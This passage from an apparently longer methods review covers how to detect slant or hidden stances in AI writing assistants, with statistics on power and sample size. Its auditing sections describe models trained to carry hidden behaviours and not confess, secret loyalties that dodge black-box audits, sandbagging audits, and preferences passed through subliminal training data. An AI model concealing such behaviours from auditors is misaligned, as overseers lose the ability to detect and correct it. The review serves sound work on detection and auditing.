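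The hand-labelled sample has to include sentences that the machine did not mark as "in favour", because checking only the marked ones reveals false positives but not misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) studied a related problem, in which a machine label is the supposed cause in an analysis rather than the outcome. In its application, correcting the misses removed all of the bias, and correcting the false positives removed none. The paper also recommends that people check the labels without knowing the outcome. In a test of indirect detection, they should not know which assistant the writer used.

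The analyst should also choose the sample by a known random procedure, rather than picking sentences that look difficult or interesting. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes design-based supervised learning, a method that remains valid however biased the machine's labels are, provided every text had a known, non-zero chance of selection for human labelling. The paper warns against replacing machine labels only where human labels exist, because the remaining machine labels can still bias the result.

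One average error rate for each group may not be enough. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examined language-model labels of forum comments and found that the errors can follow the pattern a researcher wants to study. Overall agreement with human labels did not reveal this, and correcting for average error rates did not fix it. An analyst who wants to know whether the slant is stronger in the conclusions of essays than in their openings therefore needs hand labels from both. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) checked its language-model judges on this kind of sample, 200 model-written texts spread evenly over ten topics and two experimental conditions.

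With a fixed budget for human labels, an analyst can make the corrected estimates more precise by keeping the machine's probabilities instead of only its labels (*Beyond Hard Labels*, 2026). A sentence with a 55% probability of being in favour gets the same label as one with 95%, although the first is far more likely to be mislabelled.

### Posts before and after a model improves them

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured how language models change the opinions in social media posts, and they checked their scoring method more thoroughly than most. For each topic, they combined five classifiers, each based on a different embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They averaged the embeddings of human texts labelled "in favour" and, separately, those of texts labelled "against". A new text gets a score between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), depending on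 which average it resembles more.

The researchers set aside 20 labelled texts from each side of every topic to adjust the scores and weight the classifiers. The combined score put 90.1% of sentences from a collection of arguments and 86.6% of Twitter posts on the correct side. By topic, accuracy ranged from 81.6% for posts on feminism to 93.4% for arguments about cloning. The best single classifier was almost as accurate as all five together, but using several ensures that the results don't depend on one embedding model.

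The main analysis used up to 200 Twitter posts from each side of six topics. A model received requests such as "Improve the following post". Each request had three wordings, and the model replied five times to each wording. The researchers subtracted the score of the original post from the score of each new version. For example, a mildly feminist post went from 0.704 to 0.965, a shift of 0.261.

A single post could therefore contribute 15 shifts, which are not independent, so the researchers used a mixed-effects model, a regression that lets each post and each wording of the request have its own typical shift. The model also includes whether the original post was for or against the topic, to separate a general push in one direction from a tendency to exaggerate the user's existing view. Gemma 3 12B had a significant directional shift on all six topics, whereas Qwen3-8B had one only on feminism.

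The researchers left out posts that changed sides because they thought users would be unlikely to share them, and this removed a lot of text. When Gemma improved posts against feminism, 61% of the new versions scored as in favour of it, while only 0.4% of posts in favour changed to against. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with the posts that changed sides back in.

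Some of these changes clearly reverse the writer's opinion. One writer mocked a report of cracking ice with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and the model produced an earnest post calling for climate action. Other changes are harder to interpret. When a Clinton supporter jokingly asked her campaign to stop sending emails, the model wrote a more enthusiastic version of the same joke, and the score rose from 0.718 to 0.984. The writer intended to vote for Clinton in both versions, so the score seems to measure tone as well as opinion.

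The accuracy figures come from human-written texts, but the shifts compare human-written texts with model-rewritten ones. If the classifiers score polished prose as more favourable, they would register a shift towards "in favour" even where the opinion hadn't changed. This error can't explain all the shifts, because posts on atheism moved the other way. Hand-labelling a sample of the rewritten posts would show how much it contributes.

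As a check, the researchers planted stances of different strengths in Gemma by adding one of six statements to its instructions. These ranged from "You strongly support conservative views" through "You lean conservative" and "You lean liberal" to "You strongly support liberal views". They then compared the results with those from the original instructions. The more liberal the statement, the more the results shifted in favour of traditionally liberal topics. The trends were clearest for posts about politicians, where scores rose for Hillary Clinton and fell for Donald Trump.

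The scores therefore respond to a planted stance and put different strengths in roughly the right order, which few other experiments on assisted writing have tested. But the check doesn't establish which score means no slant. If the classifiers scored every polished post 0.1 too high, the trend from conservative to liberal would look the same, and a model with no slant would seem to have one. The strengths are also defined only in words, so "strongly support" isn't necessarily twice as strong as "support".

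The models' stated opinions would have been a poor substitute for these scores, because the two were only moderately correlated and pointed in opposite directions on atheism.

In a second experiment, the researchers used a language-model judge instead of their classifiers. They studied a feature of the social network X in which the model Grok explains other people's posts, using 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts on abortion. GPT-5.4 labelled 1,170 of Grok's claims as for abortion, against it or neutral, guided by five examples of each. These examples determined which claims counted as neutral. A statistic on the safety of abortion counted as "for", while one on the number of new state restrictions counted as neutral.

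Grok's claims supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points (95% credible interval 9 to 38). Including a single guideline from X's instructions, to be truthful and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary, raised the difference by 20 points. A judge that labeled claims as pro-life too readily could produce part of the 24 points, but it would probably make similar mistakes with and without the guideline, so the 20-point increase is stronger evidence than the 24-point difference.

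No person chose or edited the text in either experiment, so both measure a model's slant before users can change it. Users might not change much, since participants in the study by Röttger and colleagues edited the AI's paragraphs only 23% of the time, even though the researchers had asked them to keep editing until the text reflected their opinion. People posting under their own names might be more careful than these participants, who were paid and wrote about randomly assigned political topics.

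## Finding a stance the analyst has not been told

A scorer can count sentences for and against a car ban only after somebody has decided to measure opinions on car bans. Jakesch and colleagues knew which opinion to measure because they had planted a view about social media in their assistant. Their analysis was confirmatory, testing one question on one scale with a predicted direction. An auditor who suspects that an assistant favours something, but doesn't know what, has the harder job of discovering both the topic and the assistant's stance on it.

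An analyst who asks a slightly different question can miss a strong stance. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, students with the biased assistant described women as much less independent than men. An analyst who had the same career-plan essays but didn't think to separate them by gender would find that, on average, 59% of the sentences were independent and goal-directed with the biased assistant and 66% with the neutral one. That difference is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be chance, and it wouldn't point to gender. The researchers' planned comparison gave a difference of about 3.2 standard errors from the same essays.

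### From two piles of essays to a list of differences

Before reading anything, the analyst should divide the users at random into an exploration half and a held-out half. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) splits its text collections this way, but by text rather than by author. User outputs have to be split by person. A baker may mention bread in every essay, and if her essays end up in both halves, "mentions bread" could pass the check meant to catch such accidents.

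The analyst then looks for differences between the two groups in the exploration half. The simplest method counts words and short phrases and lists those that are much more common in one group. A topic model sorts the vocabulary into themes, so the analyst might see that one group writes more about shops and less about air quality. These methods take little compute, but the analyst still has to interpret the results. The word "deliveries", for example, could appear in an argument for or against the car ban.

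A language model can propose differences between two collections of texts as plain statements, such as "argues that the ban would hurt small shops". Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, showed GPT-3 five texts from each collection and had it complete a sentence about how they differed. They repeated this with other texts until they had 60 proposals. Collections can overlap, so a random handful of texts may not show the difference. They therefore trained a classifier to tell the collections apart and drew many of the examples from the texts it was most confident about. Choosing examples this way would matter with assisted essays, because many users accept little of the assistant's text.

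Most proposals will be wrong, or true only of the few texts in the prompt, so the analyst tests each one on the held-out users. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues define a proposal's validity as the share of texts in one collection that fit it minus the share in the other. If 30% of one group's held-out essays argue that the ban would hurt shops and 18% of the other group's do, the validity is 12 percentage points. The analyst then uses a significance test to check how easily chance could produce a difference that large.

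The measured size of a difference can depend a great deal on who does the checking. In speeches on immigration by Presidents Obama and Trump, the researchers' system proposed that Obama's more often argued for the fair treatment of immigrants. The difference was 35 points when a language model judged the speeches, but 16 when people judged a held-out sample. The model had used the exploration half, where chance patterns inflate the estimate, and it may also have counted too many speeches as fitting the description.

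Finally, the analyst has to correct for the number of proposals tested. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with

k / (number of tests) × accepted share of false findings

and keeps everything up to the last p-value that falls below its threshold. Say that an analyst tests ten proposals, accepts a 10% share of false findings, and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.021 and 0.035, with the other six above 0.1. The first four thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so four proposals survive. Dividing the customary 5% level by ten would have kept only one.

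This procedure also protects specificity. If the tests are roughly independent, the analyst will report a difference in at most about 10% of trials where both groups used the same assistant. The procedure does not filter out real differences unrelated to values. For example, if one assistant writes longer sentences, "uses long sentences" will remain significant after any correction.

### Tests with known differences

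How often such a system finds the right answer depends heavily on the test. Zhong, Snell and colleagues used 54 collections that people had already sorted into two classes and described. Their best system produced a description close to the human one for 41 of them (76%), but it had five attempts at each, and ten of the 41 were only near matches, such as "is about sports team" for "is about sports".

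The 2023 test was much stricter. A language model wrote 300 pairs of text collections that differed in two ways. For example, one collection might be in English and mostly about sport, the other in French and mostly about art. The language differed in every text, while the topic fitted 60% to 100% of them. The system received a goal, such as finding out how the topics differ, and had to give one answer that meant the same as the true difference. With GPT-4 writing the proposals, it succeeded in 27% of cases. Accuracy fell to 15% without the goal, to 8% without the step that checks proposals against the texts, and to 5% without either.

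Newer models would probably do better. But assisted writing has a close parallel to the distracting difference in language, since two groups may differ more clearly in polish or length than in any stance. The gain from stating a goal is encouraging because an auditor can ask how the values in two sets of essays differ without knowing which values to expect.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) came closer to planting a stance. A sparse autoencoder is a program that breaks down the internal activity of a language model reading a text into many separate features. Most features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as mentions of dogs. The researchers could therefore label each text with the concepts it contained, out of about 61,500, without choosing those concepts beforehand.

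Researchers mixed ten model-written texts with planted patterns, such as conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone, into 990 ordinary ones. They then searched for pairs of concepts that appeared together unusually often although their meanings were unrelated, and the planted pairs stood out. A language model given all the texts and asked to list up to ten such patterns found the planted ones only some of the time, and shuffling the texts could change its answer.

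Searching for pairs was necessary for the career plans, because independence differed clearly between the assistants only in combination with gender. The researchers knew which pairs they had planted, but an analyst who didn't would have to pick them out from all the other unusual pairs. The researchers acknowledge that this takes some manual effort.

The same methods can compare two versions of a model by their replies. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had an original and a fine-tuned model answer the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. One method used a language model to propose differences, and another used a sparse autoencoder. A judge then tested the proposals on 500 further prompts, deciding which model's reply showed the proposed behaviour more strongly, or whether neither showed it.

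They report two figures for each proposal. Its frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears, and its accuracy is the share of those on which it appears in the predicted model. The overall difference between the models combines the two:

difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Both methods found that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This proposal had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (about 17 of the 500 prompts), so the overall difference was 3.4 points. A habit that appeared in every reply but leaned the predicted way only 51.7% of the time would produce the same difference. An analyst who ranked proposals by this difference alone couldn't tell a rare but consistent stance from a slight stylistic tendency.

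Neither method found the planted behaviour in a second model, which assumed that its user was a woman. Both instead detected shorter, less detailed replies and occasional failures, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. The researchers later found that few of the prompts were likely to bring out the assumption and that the model never stated it, so comparing more replies of the same kind would hardly have helped.

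### Blind tests on altered models

In a blind auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and other teams, who don't know what it is, try to identify it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to pursue high rewards by exploiting flaws in how they are awarded. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found this objective. The result is impressive, but all the teams investigated the same objective, so it is weak evidence of how often such audits would succeed with others.

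People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an investigator agent, a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that questions the altered model on its own. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing a model that behaves that way. They then trained the models not to confess, also using one of two methods, making 56 models. The smaller versions that Kane and colleagues screened came from the same project.

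In each run, the agent investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then listed ten guesses. The run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten described the planted behaviour. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Also summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
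| Also a version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Also a tool that starts many replies for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Also a tool that makes the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Also a tool that makes the model continue many plain texts | 58.0% |

In the three most successful setups, a second language model wrote a wide variety of inputs and returned all the results. When the agent had to write the inputs for the same techniques itself, it did no better than with ordinary conversation. The agent never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

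How the researchers planted the behaviour made at least as much difference. Success averaged 51% across tools for the easiest combination of training methods, in which the assistant learned the behaviour from documents describing it and learned not to confess by imitating replies that revealed nothing. It averaged 22% for the hardest, in which the assistant learned from example conversations and was also penalized directly for confessing. The detection rate for one kind of planted stance may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another.

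Some behaviours were also much harder to identify than others. Using ordinary conversation, the agent identified the model that withholds information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but the one that defers to mistaken users in only 17. For one version of the model that opposes AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. This model expresses its scepticism of regulation when discussing specific legislation, so an agent that asks only general questions sees little evidence of it. Two of the tools that supplied varied inputs raised the figure to 15 of 16.

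The agent sometimes reached the wrong conclusion even when it had the evidence. One model becomes more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and the summaries from Petri described this directly, but the agent misread it as a tendency to flatter and agree.

Allowing ten guesses makes these success rates rather generous. The test is a fair challenge only because the agent didn't have the list of behaviours; with the list, it could have chosen ten of the 14 at random and succeeded 71% of the time. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, and the agent couldn't answer that a model had none, so the results measure recovery but not specificity.

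False alarms can be a serious problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blind team judged five models, three of them harmless, and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones in the first phase. The models' builders had given them odd but innocent habits to mislead the team, so an ordinary model might cause fewer false alarms. But ordinary models have odd habits too, and an analyst asked to find a hidden stance has a reason to suspect them.

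### Naming the preference

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta in a small Llama model. The model revealed the preference when asked about favourite animals or sodas, but hardly ever on unrelated subjects. Petri and the AuditBench agent then investigated each model in 30 sessions. A session counted as a success only if its conclusion named the specific preference, such as "preference for owls". Concluding that the model seemed to like animals was not enough.

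The auditors had some help. Petri's instructions included the fact that the model had a hidden preference, so reporting none would have been a mistake. Two of Petri's five sets of instructions also list animals, drinks and brands among the things to try, although Talaei and colleagues write that the auditors never received a nearby category such as animals or brands.

Petri named the owls in 37% of sessions and Fanta in 33%. These rates look less impressive because the auditor's most common wrong answer, a preference for nuclear energy, appeared in about a quarter of the sessions across both models. If the sessions are independent, someone who runs ten and accepts any positive report would have about a 94% chance of accepting this false preference at least once (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

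The researchers therefore report the share of sessions that name the planted preference. This works when somebody already knows what was planted. An auditor who didn't know would see owls named in about eleven of 30 sessions and nuclear energy in seven or eight, and could reasonably believe the assistant favors both. Running the same auditor on the unaltered model would help show which preference was planted.

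### Amplifying a faint preference

Talaei and colleagues mainly wanted to make a hidden preference easier to find. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning a model to prefer owls changes these probabilities slightly even when it writes about cooking, although the words it writes may stay the same. Other changes from the fine-tuning can also counteract the preference on unrelated subjects, which helps hide it.

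The researchers attach a small set of adjustable values, which they call a cartridge, to the original model. They train the cartridge so that the original model's probabilities match the suspected model's on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The cartridge is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it copies mainly those that recur across many prompts. If the preference recurs in this way, and the changes that hide it are scattered and inconsistent, the cartridge keeps the preference and loses much of what was hiding it.

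The researchers describe the effect with a ratio:

amplification = 1 − (effect of the omitted changes on the preference) / (original strength of the preference)

Suppose the fine-tuning pushes owl-related words up by 3 units on unrelated prompts, and the scattered changes push them down by 2. The suspected model's net push is then 1. If the cartridge omits half of the scattered changes, and the omitted half has an effect of −1, the amplification is 1 − (−1)/1 = 2. A cartridge large enough to copy everything would leave the preference as faint as before.

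The table shows the share of sessions that named the planted preference in the suspected model and in the amplified copy.

| Preference and auditor | Suspected model | Amplified copy |
|---|---|---|
| Owls, Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls, AuditBench agent | 13% | 30% |
| Fanta, Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta, AuditBench agent | 17% | 67% |

Larger copies were much less useful, as the theory predicts. A copy of the Fanta model with all of the original model's parameters chose Fanta 74% of the time when asked about sodas, but Petri identified the preference in only 47% of sessions. That copy had also learned to avoid mentioning Fanta elsewhere. In Qwen, a second family of models, amplification raised Petri's success from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta, though the auditor still failed more often than not.

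An outside analyst who has only the finished essays couldn't use this method, because it requires the original model and the suspected model's exact probabilities. It also depends on the preference being simple and consistent. Political framing and demographic stereotypes are closer to the stances in experiments with users, but the researchers leave them to later work.

Talaei and colleagues planted preferences by building on subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. As they explain it, one model can pass a preference to another, the student, through unrelated training material. In their own experiments, the models practised continuing sequences of numbers, and the student came to prefer owls. In the work by Cloud and colleagues, people, language-model classifiers and content filters all failed to detect the preference in the training material, because it lay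 in small differences in probability and not in the meaning of any word.

Text can therefore carry a preference that no reader sees. An analyst who reads a thousand essays and finds no stance can conclude at most that the essays contain no readable stance, and the assistant may still have one. Such a preference probably has little influence on users, because they read the same words as the analyst, but it could show up later when somebody asks about the subject it concerns.

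### From models to users' work

In all of these blind tests, the analyst examined a model or text the model had written, not essays, stories or decisions that people had produced with a model's help. Jakesch, Hossain, Fisher and their colleagues did collect such work, but they scored it for the stances they had planted. None of these studies is therefore a blind test of indirect detection.

Methods that succeed in auditing models may not work on users' essays. The best tools in AuditBench worked by trying a wide variety of inputs, but an analyst with finished essays has only the subjects that people happened to write about. Even auditors who can ask a model anything can miss dispositions that are active only in rare situations, as Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. A large body of users' work might contain some of these situations by chance,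 but only in a few essays among thousands.

A blind test on user outputs could adapt the rules of the tests on models and make some of them stricter. The analyst would have to name one stance instead of ten, or answer that there was none, since some pairs of essay collections would come from users of the same assistant. The experimenter would decide beforehand which answers count as equivalent. Each test would also need more users than a test that only confirms a stance the analyst has been told.

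## How weak a stance can be found, and with how many users and tasks

Whether an analyst can find a stance in users' work depends on how strong the stance is and how much work there is to examine. The main co-writing experiments can't show how quickly sensitivity falls as a stance gets weaker, because each planted its stances at a single strength, usually a high one. An experimenter could measure this with a dose series, which repeats the same trial with the stance planted at different strengths, including zero. A detection curve then plots the share of trials in which the analyst reports a stance against the stance's strength. The limit of detection is the weakest stance that the analyst finds with a stated probability, often 80%, at a stated sample size.

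### Detection curves

An experimenter can weaken a stance by slanting fewer of the assistant's suggestions, giving the slanted assistant to fewer of the users, or setting fewer tasks on which the stance matters.

In the car-ban example, the two assistants' suggestions differed by 60 percentage points. Suppose this gap moves the two groups' average essay scores half a standard deviation apart, and a smaller gap moves them proportionally less. The table shows how often the difference would be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. These percentages and the sample sizes that follow are calculations, not experimental results.

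| Gap in suggestions | 63 users per group | 250 users per group | 1,000 users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (50% and 50%) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 points (55% and 45%) | 8% | 15% | 46% |
| 20 points (60% and 40%) | 15% | 46% | 96% |
| 30 points (65% and 35%) | 29% | 80% | over 99% |
| 40 points (70% and 30%) | 46% | 96% | over 99% |
| 60 points (80% and 20%) | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

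With 63 users per group, the limit of detection, meaning the smallest gap the test would detect 80% of the time, is the full 60 points. It falls to about 30 points with 250 users per group and about 15 with 1,000, so halving the limit takes four times as many users. The first row shows the false alarm rate, which the test fixes at 5% regardless of the number of users. With a gap of 10 points and 63 users per group, about one in ten reported differences would be in the wrong direction and so wouldn't count as recoveries.

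The least certain assumption is that the effect shrinks in proportion to the slant. Users might accept mild suggestions more readily than extreme ones, in which case halving the slant would reduce the effect by less than half. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé present their results as an upper bound, because nobody is likely to release an assistant whose suggestions all challenge stereotypes. They expect a more realistic assistant to have a smaller effect, but measuring how much smaller would require an experiment with milder suggestions.

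The experimenter also has to measure how strong each planted stance is. The slant of the suggestions users see is a better measure of this than the wording of the assistant's instructions.

Jakesch and colleagues had about 500 writers in each group, enough to detect a difference of 0.18 standard deviations 80% of the time. Their planted stances moved posts by about 0.5 standard deviations compared with unassisted writing. If the effect is proportional to the strength of the stance, the experiment could have detected a stance roughly a third as strong as the ones it used.

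### Known mixtures of human and AI text

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) ran a dose series for a related problem, estimating how much of a collection of peer reviews ChatGPT had written or substantially changed. With their method, as with indirect detection, researchers can draw a conclusion about a whole collection without classifying any single text.

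The researchers started with reviews written for the machine-learning conference ICLR before ChatGPT existed, and had GPT-4 write reviews from the same kind of instructions. For each adjective, they calculated how often it appeared in human and AI sentences. Some adjectives are very informative. In the 2024 ICLR reviews, for example, "meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence as in earlier reviews.

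From these frequencies, the researchers calculated how probable any sentence x would be if a person had written it, P(x), and if the model had, Q(x). If a share α of the collection comes from the model, the probability of the sentence is

(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)

The estimate of α, the fraction of the collection that is AI text, is the value that makes the whole collection most probable. For example, if an adjective appears in 1% of human sentences, 10% of AI sentences and 2% of sentences in the collection, then about 11% of the collection is AI text, since 0.89 × 1% + 0.11 × 10% is about 2%.

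The researchers tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews that they had not used to calculate the frequencies. The mixtures had 11 known shares of AI text, from 0% to 25%, and the table shows the estimates for five of them. NeurIPS and CoRL are other conferences. The last column covers 15 journals in the Nature group, for which the researchers calculated separate word frequencies.

| True share of AI text | ICLR 2023 | NeurIPS 2022 | CoRL 2022 | Nature journals 2022 |
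|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 6.6% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 25.9% |

The estimates rise steadily and are never more than 2.4 points from the true values. However, they are above zero even when the collection contains no AI text. For ICLR, the 95% confidence interval at zero is only 1.5% to 1.7%, so more reviews would not remove this bias. An analyst who didn't know about the bias would find a little AI text in every collection. Comparing against the estimate at zero would make it possible to detect quite small amounts, because the estimate at 2.5% is clearly higher in all four columns.

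The zero dose has to come from the same kind of material as the texts being tested. When the researchers used verbs instead of adjectives, the estimate for CoRL reviews with no AI text was 4.7%, the same as for ICLR reviews with 2.5% AI text. An analyst who used the ICLR results to interpret the CoRL reviews would have wrongly reported that they contained AI text.

A dose series can also correct an estimate. The estimated share of AI text in the 2023 CoRL reviews, written after ChatGPT's release, was 6.5%. In mixtures of CoRL reviews with known shares of AI text, a true share of 2.5% gave an estimate of 4.6%, and 5% gave 6.8%. An estimate of 6.5% therefore corresponds to a true share of about 4.7%, if nothing else about the reviews had changed. The highest estimate, 16.9%, was for the conference EMNLP, but the researchers had no earlier EMNLP reviews from which to calculate what the estimate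 would be with no AI text.

The estimates also depended on how the AI text was produced. When it came from a different prompt than the one used to learn the word frequencies, a true share of 25% was estimated at 21% to 23%. When ChatGPT only corrected typos and grammar in human reviews, the estimates rose slightly, but not significantly. When it expanded short outlines into full reviews, the estimates closely matched the true shares. A detection curve measured on people who let an assistant draft their essays may therefore greatly overstate how well a stance can be detected among people who use it to check their spelling.

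A stance is probably harder to find than AI text, because words like "meticulous" can appear in a review of almost any paper, while a view on car bans shows only when the subject comes up. Liang and colleagues also had thousands of reviews from most of their sources and could make each mixture from existing texts. A test of indirect detection could likewise mix essays from slanted and neutral groups in known proportions. This would vary the share of users exposed to the stance, but it wouldn't show how people respond to milder suggestions.

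### Users needed to find one stance

The number of users needed follows from the effect size d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a group. With n users in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. The test reports a stance when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting d equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

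users per group = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The calculation assumes that each user contributes one independent score and that the groups' scores have the same spread. It needs no separate correction for low uptake or labelling errors, because d describes the scores the analyst has, which already reflect both.

| Effect size d | Users per group |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.34 | 136 |
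| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |

An analyst needs 16 users per group to find the stance planted in the posts about social media when comparing them with posts written with the opposite stance (d = 1.0). The exact number is 17, because the spread is harder to estimate in such small groups. The analyst needs 136 per group when comparing with unassisted writing if the writers take their time (d = 0.34).

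### The price of not knowing the stance

These numbers apply when an analyst tests one named stance. A blind test needs a stricter threshold because it checks many candidate stances. The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each test uses a level of 0.05%, so the observed difference has to exceed 3.48 standard errors instead of 1.96. For d = 0.5, this raises the number of users needed from 63 to about 150 per group.

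| Candidate stances | Users per group, d = 0.5 | Users per group, d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | about 390 |
| 10 | 107 | about 670 |
| 100 | 150 | about 930 |
| 3,307 | 214 | about 1,340 |

The last row uses the number of distinct values that Huang and colleagues extracted from Claude's conversations. Testing all of them takes about three and a half times as many users as testing one. A long list is therefore practical, provided that the true stance is on it and the analyst can score every essay on every candidate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would barely reduce the number of users needed here, because if only one candidate is real, its p-value usually has to meet the procedure's strictest threshold, which is about as strict as Bonferroni's.

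An analyst without a list must search for candidates in some of the essays and test them on the rest. Suppose the users are split evenly between searching and testing, and the search produces ten proposals. Testing ten proposals requires 107 users per group, so the analyst needs 214 per group in total, the same number as for testing the full list of 3,307 candidates on all the users. The ten proposals must also include the right stance, which is far from guaranteed.

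### Essays on other subjects

Most of what people write with an assistant is unrelated to any given stance. Suppose each user writes one essay, one essay in ten is on a subject where the assistant is slanted, and the effect on those essays is 0.5. The average effect across all essays is then 0.05. The number of users needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it rises from 63 per group to about 6,300.

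Unrelated essays add random variation to the average without adding any signal, so selecting the relevant essays first greatly reduces the number of users needed. The analyst then needs 63 relevant essays per group, which means collecting work from about 630 users.

The analyst must select texts in a way that does not depend on what the assistant did. If an assistant that favours the car ban also leads more of its users to write about traffic, the people who wrote about traffic in the two groups may have held different opinions beforehand, and random assignment no longer protects the comparison. Selecting by the writing task each user was given avoids this, but when users choose their own subjects, the analyst may have only the finished text to select by.

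An analyst who doesn't know the stance also doesn't know which subject is relevant, but can sort the essays by subject and test each subject separately. With ten equally common subjects and 100 candidate stances, this makes 1,000 tests. Detecting an effect of 0.5 on one subject would take about 190 essays per group on that subject, and so about 1,900 users per group. Testing the same 100 candidates on all the essays together would take about 15,000 users per group.

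### When the stance lies in a comparison

Some stances show only in how an assistant treats one group of people compared with another, like the gender bias that Hossain and colleagues planted. In their students' career plans, the gap in agency scores between essays about men and essays about women was 0.125 larger with the biased assistant than without an assistant, which could have been due to chance. Using the standard deviations in the four groups of essays involved, the number of essays needed in each group to detect such a difference 80% of the time is

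2.80² × (0.122² + 0.219² + 0.093² + 0.200²) / 0.125² ≈ 56

The experiment's sample size was between 19 and 23. An experiment of that size would detect a true difference of 0.125 only about 40% of the time, even though this is a fairly large effect, about three quarters of the typical standard deviation within a group (0.16).

Detecting a difference between two gaps takes four times as many people as detecting a simple difference of the same size. The difference between gaps depends on four averages instead of two, each with its own random error, so it needs twice as many groups and twice as many people in each.

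The difference between the biased and neutral assistants was larger, at 0.210, and about 17 essays per group would have been enough to detect it. But the planted bias was blatant, and an effect half as large would take about 66 essays per group to detect. Even these numbers may be too low, since effects that stand out in small experiments are often overestimates, so experimenters planning the next trial should assume a smaller effect than the last one found.

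### Tasks are a sample too

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an assistant favours environmental protection over business interests, and has 5,000 people write essays with it about the car ban. The analyst would get a precise estimate of the assistant's effect on those essays, but little evidence about its effect on essays about factory emissions or fishing quotas, where the effect might be weaker or absent.

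This matters only when the claim is about a broader value rather than car bans alone. The tasks are then a sample of all the tasks in which that value could show, just as the users are a sample of people.

Psychologists have long known about this problem from experiments with words. A researcher who tests people's memory for 20 words usually wants to draw a conclusion about words in general, but may calculate the uncertainty as if those 20 were the only words. Herbert Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in a 1973 paper. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases false alarms were at least ten times as common as intended, so a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one at least half the time.

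The same can happen in indirect detection. Two assistants might have no difference in values on average, but differ in their effects on any single task for incidental reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across tasks. An analyst who uses one task and considers only the variation between users would report a general difference in values about 40% of the time with 100 users per group, and about 69% of the time with 500. Adding users makes this mistake more likely because it makes the estimate more precise, but the effect being estimated is specific to that task.

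Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give formulas that take both samples into account. One of them fits an experiment in which each user has only one of the assistants but both groups do the same tasks. With p users per group and q tasks, it can take this form:

variance of the estimated effect = t²/q + 2u²/p + 2e²/(pq)

Here t is the standard deviation of the assistant's effect across tasks, u is the standard deviation of users' general leanings, and e is the standard deviation of whatever remains, such as one user's unusual opinion on one task. Adding users reduces the second and third terms but leaves t²/q unchanged. Judd and colleagues point out that the probability of detection levels off as participants are added, sometimes far below 100%, although many researchers expect that enough participants will guarantee a sensitive experiment.

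For example, if the average effect is 0.5 and t is 0.3, the standard error with one task is still 0.3 even with unlimited users. The effect is then only 1.67 times the standard error, short of the required 2.80, and the probability of detection is at most about 38%. Reaching 80% takes at least (2.80 × 0.3 / 0.5)² = 2.8 tasks, which means three in practice. The table also assumes that u is 0.6 and e is 0.8, which makes the standard deviation of a single essay equal to 1, as in the earlier calculations.

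| Tasks per user | Users needed per group | Essays per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | no number is enough | – |
| 3 | 620 | 1,860 |
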